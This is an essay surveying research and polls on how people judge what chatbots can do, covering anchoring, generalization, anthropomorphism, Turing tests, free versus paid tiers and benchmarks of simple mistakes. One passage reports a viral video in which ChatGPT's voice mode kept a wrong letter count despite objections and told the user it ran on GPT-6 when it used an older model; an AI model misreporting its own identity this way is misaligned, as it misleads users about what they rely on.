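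In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) showed 359 people the same 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. There was actually no AI. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Overall, 60 percent of the boxes were in the right place. For one group the figure rose from 40 percent in the first half to 80 percent in the second, for another it fell from 80 to 40, and for the rest it stayed at 60. Afterwards all three groups gave the AI almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness, between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7. The order had only one clear effect, which was on hard photographs with misplaced boxes. For these, the final boxes of people who had seen many early errors overlapped the original boxes by 19 percent, compared with 24 percent in the other groups.

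So order mattered little when everyone saw the same evidence and could check each answer by looking. A bad first impression may do more damage when it also affects what people try next. Its effect may also depend on expertise. Nourani and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, a bad start lowered the trust of people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw.

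### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people try a few questions and guess at the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guesswork the "human generalization function" and write it as

b(x | x′, f)

This is the probability that a person gives to model f answering question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′.

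In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgments, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and moral philosophy. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer than after a right one. When a model failed an easy question, respondents lowered their estimates for hard ones, but they raised them only a little when it passed.

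Judging what people can do from their answers to other questions is sensible. Someone who can't answer a basic question about colours probably can't do advanced chemistry either. But this inference often fails for LLMs. In one example, Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly, which made respondents more confident that it could solve a simple arithmetic problem that it actually got wrong.

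Because of this, a better model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, described here with invented numbers. Suppose a user has 300 questions: 100 in arithmetic, 100 in single-variable calculus, and 100 in multivariable calculus, which students normally learn later. Model A answers only the arithmetic questions correctly. Model B also answers all the multivariable questions correctly, but gets every single-variable question wrong.

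The user sees Model A fail at calculus and gives it only the arithmetic, so it produces 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The user then sees Model B solve a multivariable problem, assumes that it can handle the easier calculus too, and gives it everything. It produces 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs c, then

value of A = 100

value of B = 200 − 100c

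Model B is worth less than Model A whenever c is greater than 1, even though it can answer every question Model A can, plus 100 more. The same gap can also lead people to underuse a model. If the user had first tested Model B on a single-variable problem, they might have decided that it couldn't do calculus, given it only the arithmetic, and missed 100 right answers.

The researchers then compared eight real models, scoring each by how well people's confidence would match its right and wrong answers. They varied α, the weight on wrong answers. A user with a given α relies on the model only when the chance of a right answer is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). At 99 percent, it scored lowest (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

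That difference is narrow. To get it, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on the survey answers and used it to predict what people would believe, instead of asking people to judge those eight models. Respondents also saw only one answer before each revision, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. The study makes a good case that misplaced confidence can cancel out a model's advantage, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

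People also seem to expect more consistency from an AI than from a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 American crowd workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI and human partners with similar real scores in each topic. Two thirds of the workers learned the true scores after every set.

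To analyse the estimates, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between ability and difficulty:

x = f(a − d)

Here x is the number of right answers, a is ability, d is the difficulty of the questions, and f turns the difference into a score with some randomness. The researchers fitted this model to the workers' estimates instead of the real scores to infer how able the workers believed their partners to be in each topic. Believed abilities in different topics were much more closely correlated for AI partners than for human ones, though the real correlations were similar for both. The workers accepted that a person might know a lot about cities and little about video games, but expected an AI that was good at one to be good at the other. They still expected this after seeing the true scores.

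If people think this way about chatbots, a single failure will make them doubt a chatbot's other abilities. Someone who has seen a chatbot get a sum wrong will also doubt that it can edit a letter. A single success will make people more confident in its other abilities, so they may either underestimate or overestimate what it can do.

The workers also started with high expectations of AI. Without feedback, they expected an AI partner to beat them by an average of 3 points out of 12, and a human partner by only 0.8. Feedback changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end they still rated the accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. This looks like anchoring on a high first estimate rather than ignorance, because the workers had seen the scores. But the experiment took place in January 2023, two months after the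 release of ChatGPT, and covered only trivia. Computers had been good at looking up facts for decades, so people might have expected much less of AI on a task such as giving advice.

### What people hear beforehand

People usually hear about a chatbot before they use it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told people that a travel-booking bot was like either a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A control group got no comparison. A customer-support worker secretly typed the bot's replies, without knowing which description the user had read. The main experiment had 140 participants, after the researchers excluded 13 who suspected that a person was typing.

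Before the conversation, people who had read about a toddler or teenager rated the bot's expected usability at 2.41 out of 5 on average, while people who had read about an executive or professional rated it at 3.10. After the conversation, the first group rated the bot's usability higher than the second did, at 4.02 compared with 3.58. The first group was also more willing to keep using the bot.

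Anchoring should have left the low group's ratings below the high group's. If the evidence E and the fraction k were the same for both groups, the four ratings fit the earlier formula, J = A + k(E − A), when k is about 1.6 and E is about 3.4. Anchoring would give a k below 1, but these people's judgments moved past the evidence. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people rate an experience by how much better or worse it was than they expected.

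The contrast may apply more to satisfaction than to beliefs about ability. Participants rated whether the bot was easy to use and had met their requirements. Someone could be pleased that a bot described as a "toddler" had booked a flight and still doubt that it could do anything else. The bot also performed as well as a trained person, so it easily beat low expectations, which few real chatbots could have done in 2020. In a later part of the research, people were more interested in trying bots with competent-sounding descriptions. People with a low opinion of a system may therefore never try it and find out that it is better than they expected.

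In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used real models and got a result closer to anchoring. Their 162 participants each worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. They first read a page giving the model's name, release year and capability scores, but for two thirds of them the page described a different model from the same company. Some people thus used GPT-5 believing it was GPT-3.5, or the reverse. Everyone then used the model to produce an image, write a message to an employer and make up funny acronyms.

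Before using their model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if the page had oversold it and 4.79 if the page had undersold it. Using the model brought the ratings closer together, but the researchers report that the gap did not fully close. The oversold group still gave higher ratings even though its models were weaker on average, since the best model can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold. However, people used the models for only one session, and the gap might have closed after a week.

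The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an undersold model sent fewer and longer messages and treated it more like a collaborator. People with an oversold model sent many short requests and submitted text closer to the model's wording. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had used, not on what they had read about it.

Morabito and colleagues go further and argue that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. In their experiment, changes in people's ratings had almost no relation to the quality of the work they produced, but a strong relation to whether they felt the model had met their expectations. This evidence is less convincing, partly because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better.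 That much noise could easily hide a real link between quality and opinion. Asking whether a model met someone's expectations is also close to asking whether their opinion of it went up. But the experiment gives a good reason to hide a model's name when asking people to compare it with others.

The results of the two experiments may differ because one description was more informative than the other. "GPT-3.5" is the name of a real product with known faults, so a user could reasonably count it as evidence and blame the model for a mediocre result. People can infer little about how a booking system works from the word "toddler", and they may have stopped thinking of the bot that way as soon as it answered sensibly.

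### Seeing too much in a system

Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" worry that they encourage the ELIZA effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about either LLMs or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The researchers wrote two versions of each text. One stated that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

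The participants answered questions before and after reading, including who is responsible when an AI causes harm and whether AI will match human doctors within 10 to 20 years. The human-sounding language had little or no effect on their answers. The researchers weighed the evidence for no effect against the evidence for one, so this result is more than a failure to find a difference. The survey could detect changes in opinion, because the views of a separate group of 97 people shifted after they read articles about the dangers of AI.

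The null result is useful, but it covers only part of the worry. Most of the questions were about AI's place in society, and someone could start to believe that a chatbot understood them without changing their mind about who is liable for its mistakes. ELIZA's users also talked with a program, which may have a much stronger effect than reading about one. The participants had probably read about AI many times before, so a few more pages in either style may have made little difference.

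Many current LLMs write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and chatbots often show users these steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing the steps makes people more likely to see a mind at work and let it decide for them. It adds that people must also believe the system knows better than they do, since few would let just anyone calculate a dose of medicine. The paper cites research showing that the visible steps don't always match the process that produced the answer, and it recommends discouraging people from asking models to explain their answers.

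The argument is plausible, but its claim that people already defer to AI in this way rests on anecdote. The paper also accepts that a chain of thought can make answers more accurate, so a user who trusts a model more when it reasons at length may be partly right. To test the argument, researchers could give two groups identical answers, show the steps to only one group, and ask both to predict which of the model's later answers will be correct.

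In the cooking-video experiment, Nourani and colleagues showed about half of their students the video clips and confidence scores behind each result as explanations. The explanations made students more confident when they predicted what the tool would find in new images, but no more accurate. Students with explanations were right 59.9 percent of the time, against 60.1 percent for those without, and guessing would give about 50 percent. The explanations contained no human-sounding reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether such reasoning would have made the false confidence worse.

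In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people overestimate how similar an AI's choices are to human ones. Participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would make the same choices they had.

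The researchers describe a person's prediction as

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b

where b is the difference between the model's real choice and the average human choice. A perfectly accurate person has ρ = 0 and r = 1. As an invented example, suppose the average person would put $60 into a risky investment, GPT-4o would put in $90, and you would put in $40. If your ρ is 0.5 and your r is 0.3, you will predict 20 + 30 + 9 = $59, which is far below the true figure and close to what an ordinary person would do.

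People who had used generative AI more were no better at predicting its choices. This suggests that familiarity may not correct such errors, although the researchers only recorded people's experience and didn't assign it, and they tested one model on problems that have no right answer. People also projected their own choices onto other humans to about the same extent, so the habit may be a general way of guessing what anyone will do rather than something that chatbots provoke.

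### ELIZA takes the Turing test again

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, included ELIZA in three Turing tests as a baseline for modern models. In *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023), 652 people played 1,810 games on a public website, chatting for up to five minutes and then deciding whether their partner was human. For *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* (2024), they recruited 500 people and assigned partners at random. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each partner was judged to be human.

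| Partner | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 27 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 50 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 41 (best prompt) | 54 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | not tested | not tested | 73 |
| People | 63 | 67 | 27 (against GPT-4.5) |

The 2023 result attracted attention because a program from the 1960s had beaten GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. In the version of the paper that Jones and Bergen published the following year, the gap was smaller, with judges taking the older program for a human 22 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 20 percent of the time. Judges in 2023 also took more than a third of the real people for machines.

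Jones and Bergen suggested three reasons for ELIZA's success, based partly on what judges had written. Its replies were short and noncommittal, so it rarely gave itself away by getting a fact wrong or knowing something obscure. It also lacked the helpful, friendly and wordy manner that judges expected from chatbots. And some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI, so they decided it must be a person being deliberately unhelpful.

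That last inference was wrong but reasonable. Somebody who visits a website to test modern AI has no reason to expect a program from 1966, and uncooperative people are common online. The judges compared their partner with the chatbots they knew, found little resemblance, and concluded that it wasn't a chatbot. This differs from the ELIZA effect, because they didn't think that a program understood them. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, its style was already shaping some people's idea of what a machine sounds like. The judges' explanations are weak evidence for how they made up their minds, though, since people often can't say what influenced them.

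The later tests show how much the results depended on a model's instructions. GPT-3.5's score rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2024, most likely because of better prompting. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent when Jones and Bergen told it to act like a shy young person who used internet slang, but only 36 percent without the character. GPT-4o, also without a character, scored 21 percent, slightly less than ELIZA, even though it could write a working program or summarise a contract and ELIZA could do neither. So the test measured how well a program avoided seeming like a machine for five minutes, rather than how capable it was, and a capable assistant with its usual manners did poorly.

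### From one system to the next

People bring habits from one chatbot to another. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot for the first time. All of them had used other chatbots or voice assistants, and they already had firm but conflicting ideas about how to write a prompt. Some gave as much detail as possible, while others kept their prompts short because they thought the system would miss things in a long request. Most saw Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results, which was close to how it worked, and they watched for hidden advertising as they would on Google.

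The students' habits from reading academic papers also misled them. A citation in a paper normally supports the sentence it follows, and the students usually trusted Copilot's citations without opening them. One student, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a cited page and at first thought it was reliable because it came from a health service. The student noticed that the page was about SAGE & THYME, a training in talking to people in distress, only when the interviewer asked what it described. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show what the students would have believed if they had never used a search engine or another chatbot.

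The second half of the research on blurred photographs is the closest thing to an experiment on successive releases. Pesenti and colleagues had another 354 people check boxes placed by a supposed AI in two sessions. In the first, the AI was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time, depending on the group, and people's boxes overlapped the AI's by an average of 42, 57 and 70 percent, respectively. The researchers then announced an update, and after a five-second wait everyone saw the same 40 new photographs, with 60 percent of the AI's boxes in the right place. In this second session, the overlap averaged 63, 62 and 61 percent, and the groups' ratings of the AI were also nearly the same.

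The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. Their results are good evidence against a lasting anchoring effect, but the experiment made it easy for people to change their minds. Everyone had to try the updated system 40 times and could see immediately whether it was right. A person who gave up on a chatbot two years ago doesn't have to try the new version, and may not be able to tell whether its answer to a legal or medical question is correct. The researchers also compared averages for the whole session, so they could have missed an anchoring effect that faded after a few photographs.

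None of these experiments follows the same people across successive releases of a real model. Jones and Bergen ran their tests in different years but didn't track the same judges across them. A suitable study would randomly give people a weak or a strong chatbot for several months, then move everyone to the same new model. Before and after the change, and again at the next release, participants would predict which unfamiliar tasks the model could do. If those who had started with the weak chatbot still predicted fewer successes after equal experience with the new model, that would be much better evidence of anchoring on old chatbots than any experiment so far has provided.

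## What the public believes chatbots can do, 2023–2026

Most surveys about AI measure whether people like it, trust it or worry about it. Few measure what people think it can do. One exception is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which includes a quiz on what AI can do. Anyone judging whether the public overrates or underrates chatbots therefore has to rely partly on answers to other questions.

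### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults in the United States. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, used their public data to analyse the answers about mechanism. Asked what an AI chatbot does when it responds to a prompt, 45 percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent said a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28 percent chose the answer the survey counted as correct, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

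The less popular wrong answers describe real systems. ELIZA followed a script, and a customer-support worker typed the travel-booking bot's replies in the experiment by Khadpe and colleagues. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, 39 percent chose the correct answer, that the system had read huge amounts of text. Another 33 percent said that programmers had written down rules, which is roughly how ELIZA worked, and 23 percent said that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. This last answer is partly right, because developers do use answers that people have written or rated, but only after the model has learned from a far larger amount of ordinary text.

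A fifth of Americans took an LLM for a scripted program. This may be the reverse ELIZA effect, but their answers don't show where they got the idea. Many companies' help windows do run on scripts, so some people may have been describing a chatbot they had recently used. Older people chose "programmers wrote rules" more often, perhaps because they were anchored to the software they grew up with, or because they had read less about how developers train LLMs.

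Regular chatbot users did no better than everyone else on the question about prompts. Twenty-seven percent of them chose next-word prediction and 44 percent chose the database. This isn't very surprising, because an answer looks the same whether a program retrieved it or composed it.

A wrong idea of how chatbots work can lead people to trust them too much or too little. Mishra worries about too much trust, since someone who thinks a chatbot looks up verified facts has little reason to check them. SMACNA's *January AI Reality Check* (2026), from a trade association of sheet metal contractors, adds that people who think a chatbot searches a database may settle for a short prompt, because they assume it only has to match keywords. A tenant who types "letter landlord leak" and gets a bland letter may decide that chatbots can only write bland letters, when a paragraph about the leak would have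 produced a much better one. The same tenant might believe every word if the chatbot quoted a housing law. Neither Mishra nor SMACNA reports data linking the belief to what people do, so these effects are reasonable guesses.

The database answer has also become less wrong over time. An interview published by Penn State explains that language models work from the probability of the next word while search engines retrieve information, and suggests that combining the two could make up for the weaknesses of each. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so a person who has watched one list its sources might reasonably pick the database as the nearest option. People may also hold several pictures of AI at once. One man polled for Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* said AI felt like a "tutor, job counselor, and database rolled into one".

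A chatbot that looks things up can still get the answer wrong. In a 2024 test described in the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers gave ChatGPT's search feature 200 quotations from news publishers. It returned partly or entirely wrong answers for 153 of them and acknowledged only seven times that it couldn't answer accurately. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but the test shows why someone who understands roughly how a search tool works can still trust it too much.

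The correct answer doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Someone who knows that an LLM predicts words may also believe that it's a stochastic parrot that must fail at anything new. The survey's word "guessing" encourages this belief by making the process sound unreliable. So the 28 percent who were right about the mechanism may include people who badly underrate chatbots, and some who were wrong may have a good sense of what a chatbot can do for them.

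About half of the respondents (51 percent) knew that "hallucination" means a chatbot stating something false as fact, while 21 percent thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18 percent that it gets overwhelmed by too many questions. This question tested vocabulary, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant knows that chatbots invent things, but may never have heard the word for it.

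### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots, either in general or by brand, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, published that June. Robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, came second with 8 percent. Another 7 percent named images and videos, and 6 percent named generative AI or LLMs.

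Chatbots are the most common association by a wide margin, but most people named something else or nothing in particular. The seven largest categories add up to only 61 percent. This makes general questions about "AI" hard to interpret, since respondents may be rating very different things, such as ChatGPT or a killer robot.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, a question taken from the polling company Ipsos. Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but others had pictured voice assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools, or something futuristic they had never used.

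People's answers depended even more on whether they had considered effects on society as well as on individuals. Among those who had thought only about individuals, 62 percent agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also thought about effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. Both groups may have had the same opinion of what ChatGPT can do. However, the interviewer asked for reasons only after people had answered, so some may have come up with reasons to fit their answers.

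In Pew's survey, 51 percent of adults said they didn't use chatbots, and only 18 percent felt extremely or very confident about using them. But the share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 percent in August 2024 to 44 percent in February 2026. Many people may therefore be starting from an old chatbot they have only read about or seen in somebody else's video.

### Trust

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults that gets closer to beliefs about ability, because it measured whether people trust what chatbots tell them. Between 63 and 71 percent trusted information from LLMs at least somewhat on public services, climate change, the law, health and elections, compared with 38 percent on personal relationships. Far fewer trusted LLMs "very much", from about 10 percent on relationships to 24 percent on climate change.

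People generally trusted LLMs less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media. The public seems neither to dismiss chatbots as an old trick nor to believe everything they write. It is harder to tell whether people trust chatbots too much, because that depends on how accurate the chatbots are on each topic, which the survey could not measure.

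Enock and Margetts found that people who used an LLM at least once a week were much more likely to trust one, with odds 3.3 to 4.5 times as high as those of less regular users, depending on the topic. Odds ratios sound larger than the differences in percentages they represent. If half of the less regular users trusted LLMs on some topic, for example, odds four times as high would mean that 80 percent of regular users did. Regular users may trust chatbots more because they have seen them do well. People who distrust chatbots probably also stop using them or never start, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

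The sample probably overstates both use and trust. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website where volunteers complete studies. Of those recruited, 93 percent had used an LLM, compared with 58 percent of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

The survey also provides evidence about the ELIZA effect. Only 12 percent of regular users said that talking to an LLM felt "not at all" human-like, while 45 percent said it felt slightly human-like, 36 percent moderately, and 5 percent completely. Nearly a third used LLMs for personal or emotional support at least occasionally, and a quarter for deep and meaningful conversation. But a conversation can feel human to someone who knows that it isn't. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with a program she had watched him build, and many of these users may likewise know that they are talking to a program.

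### Whether AI has experiences

Asking people whether they think AI feels anything tests the ELIZA effect more directly. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it perceived things and had feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among the researchers.

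The averages were higher, at 16 and 12 percent, because a minority in each group gave much larger numbers. Still, most people in 2024 didn't think their chatbot had feelings. The public's median was higher for future dates, at 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100. The researchers' medians for those years also rose, to 25 and 70 percent.

In the same survey, most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. A majority of the researchers didn't think so for any task on the list. The public's view may matter more for judgments of capability than the previous result, because someone who holds it and is fairly sure that AI has no experiences will conclude that AI can't yet do these jobs as well as people. That conclusion follows logically, but the premise that these jobs require experience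 is doubtful. Readers can check whether a novel is coherent, for instance, without knowing whether its author felt anything.

People can underestimate chatbots in this way without ever having used an old one. They may also partly disagree about what the jobs are. People who think, as Weizenbaum did, that a therapist has to share in the patient's experience may accept that a chatbot could reduce a patient's anxiety as much as a human therapist does, and still say that it isn't doing the same job.

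### Experts are more hopeful, which is a different matter

News reports often cite a large gap between experts' and the public's views of AI as evidence that ordinary people don't understand it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the best-known figures, which come from Pew surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Seventy-three percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of the public. The figures were 69 and 21 percent for the economy, and 84 and 44 percent for medical care.

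These questions are about whether AI will do good. A translator who thinks AI already translates as well as she does has good reason to expect it to make her working life worse, while a computer scientist who thinks it translates rather badly might still expect to benefit from it. The usual gap would then appear, with the computer scientist more optimistic, even though the translator thinks AI is better at translating.

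Answers to Pew's question about the number of jobs also suggest that the public doesn't think of AI as a toy. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of experts. But people may have been thinking about employers as much as about AI, since a company can replace workers with a machine that does the job worse. The experts also have reasons for optimism. Pew chose them because they had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, and people rarely spend a career on something they expect to do harm.

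The AI Index's evidence about capability comes from a separate set of forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the public and the experts disagreed about how capable AI would become, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. But the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, which OpenAI's agents did in September 2026.

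People seem to have noticed that AI is changing. In a poll published in March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Nearly two thirds of respondents to Pew's 2026 survey thought it was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). People who say AI has surprised them have revised their opinion at least once, but they may not have revised it enough, since someone anchored to an earlier impression could be surprised by every new model.

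### Old versions and free versions

A popular explanation for why people underrate AI is that they have used only the weaker versions. In 2023, ChatGPT's free tier ran on GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use the much better GPT-4. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, discussed the effect that December in remarks reproduced by Willison (2023). When he asked audiences which version they had used, nearly everyone raised a hand for the free one and almost no one did for GPT-4. He thought OpenAI's decision to give away the "bad" AI had kept people from seeing why a minority of users were so excited about something that "elicits a shrug from everyone else".

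The entrepreneur Matt Shumer made a similar argument in February 2026. He has a business interest in persuading people that they underrate AI, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. In April the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, agreed that many people had tried a free chatbot the year before and let it shape their views too much. But he thought that even the most expensive subscription would not impress everyone, because the largest recent gains were in programming, mathematics and research.

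Karpathy gave two reasons for this. Developers can automatically check whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct, and use the result to train the model. They have no such check for a wedding speech or advice about a difficult sister. Companies also earn more from technical customers, so they put more effort into technical work. A programmer who has watched a model restructure a large codebase in an hour may therefore disagree with someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner about how fast AI is improving, even though each is right about their own use.

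Most people use chatbots for tasks closer to planning dinner than to technical work. Pew found, according to the Social Science Research Council, that about four in ten American adults use them to search for information, the most common purpose. Thirty-eight percent of workers use them for tasks at work, some of which will be technical. If Karpathy is right, giving everybody the best model would change fewer minds than Mollick suggests.

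It is hard to say how many people use the best models. Mollick's evidence was a show of hands among people who came to hear him talk. The Next Web reports that 44 percent of American adults use ChatGPT, but that figure includes both subscribers and free users. Enock and Margetts asked people how often they used LLMs, how long they had been using them, and whether they typed or spoke, but not which model they used or whether they paid for it.

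The difference between free and paid versions has also changed since 2023. In February 2025, a writer for the Columbia Journalism Review who wanted to get her news from ChatGPT chose GPT-4o, the model that came with a free account. She still paid 20 dollars so she could ask unlimited questions. GPT-4o was better than GPT-4, which Mollick's audiences had never tried, so free users in early 2025 had a better model than subscribers had in 2023. Subscribers by then had newer models that reasoned at length before answering, so free users were still behind, but the model they used had improved. Someone who tried the free version in 2023 and never returned would have missed this improvement.

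The writer had picked the free model because she gathered that most people were using it, which is also the best reply to the free-tier argument. A free chatbot's mistakes affect the people who rely on it, even when a model on a 200-dollar subscription would have answered correctly. A school deciding whether its pupils should use a free chatbot for homework should test that chatbot.

People go wrong when they apply what they know about one version to another. If ChatGPT keeps getting a free user's questions wrong, that doesn't justify concluding that AI can't answer them. Nor does seeing a better model succeed justify a subscriber in assuring the free user that theirs will. A free user who does conclude that AI can't answer their questions may never have seen the better model, which is ignorance rather than anchoring.

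The free-tier argument can also become an excuse. There is nearly always a newer or more expensive model, so an enthusiast can answer any complaint by saying that the critic used the wrong one. That reply is worth something only if the enthusiast puts the same question to the better model several times and shows the answers.

### Failures that go viral

Many people's idea of current AI comes from short videos of it failing. One from September 2026 showed a man asking ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It answered three. It spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, but still answered three however often he objected. It had also told him that it ran on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

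*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode still used an older model called GPT-Live-1, which could pass difficult questions to a more powerful model but had not done so here. The man asked why it hadn't when he kept telling it to check, and the employee said this was a good point.

Landymore accepts that this may mean GPT-6 wasn't at fault, but asks how many users could know that a product sometimes gives their questions to a weaker model. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI. A viewer who concluded that OpenAI's newest model couldn't count the letters in a word would be wrong about GPT-6. The mistake would not be due to anchoring or carelessness, because the product itself had identified the model as GPT-6.

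Landymore's conclusion that chatbots are "as prone as ever" to getting simple questions wrong is less convincing, because one video of an older model can't show whether newer ones have improved. People share clips of failures because they are funny, and have little reason to share one of a chatbot counting letters correctly. Someone who sees one failure a week online can't tell whether chatbots fail once in ten questions or once in ten million. The clips may still strongly affect what people believe, since Vafa and colleagues found that people revise their estimates more after a wrong answer than after a right one.

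### Which simple mistakes the best models still make

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that a Google team published on 24 November, is a much better guide to these failures. The team collected popular social media posts about models getting easy things wrong and identified the basic skills involved, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic, and noticing when a question rests on a false assumption. They then wrote new questions, so that models couldn't have learned the answers from the posts.

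Each question had to be easy to explain and easy for ordinary people to answer, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from an advanced model. The researchers tried each question four times on five models available in mid-2026, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. In one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

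The finished test has 544 questions, in groups of four variations on the same task. Kelly and colleagues gave it to 18 models and scored them in several ways. The table shows the results for the five best.

| What the model had to do | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| Give the right answer on a single try | 96 to 98 percent |
| Get at least one right answer within a family, given four chances | 100 percent |
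| Be right every time, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5 to 92.4 percent (average 85.8) |

The best models can do every kind of task in the test, but not all of them reliably. The difference between the first row and the last is smaller than it may look, because even rare errors add up. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). People would also make occasional mistakes over hundreds of such questions.

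The top models gave a wrong answer on only 2 to 4 percent of single tries. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the model that scored 92.4 percent, and says that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That 8 percent is how often the best model fell short of a perfect run, which is easy to misread as its error rate. Even the 2 to 4 percent rate overstates how often a user would see a mistake, because the researchers had removed the easy questions that every model in their trial got right.

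The stricter score is the right one for some purposes. An occasional mistake is tolerable when someone asks a chatbot to count the people in a holiday photograph, but not when a warehouse uses a model to count boxes all day with nobody checking. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests hide this unreliability because they measure the best that a model can do. A sceptic who says that chatbots are too unreliable to leave alone with a simple job may therefore have a good case, even if all their examples are out of date.

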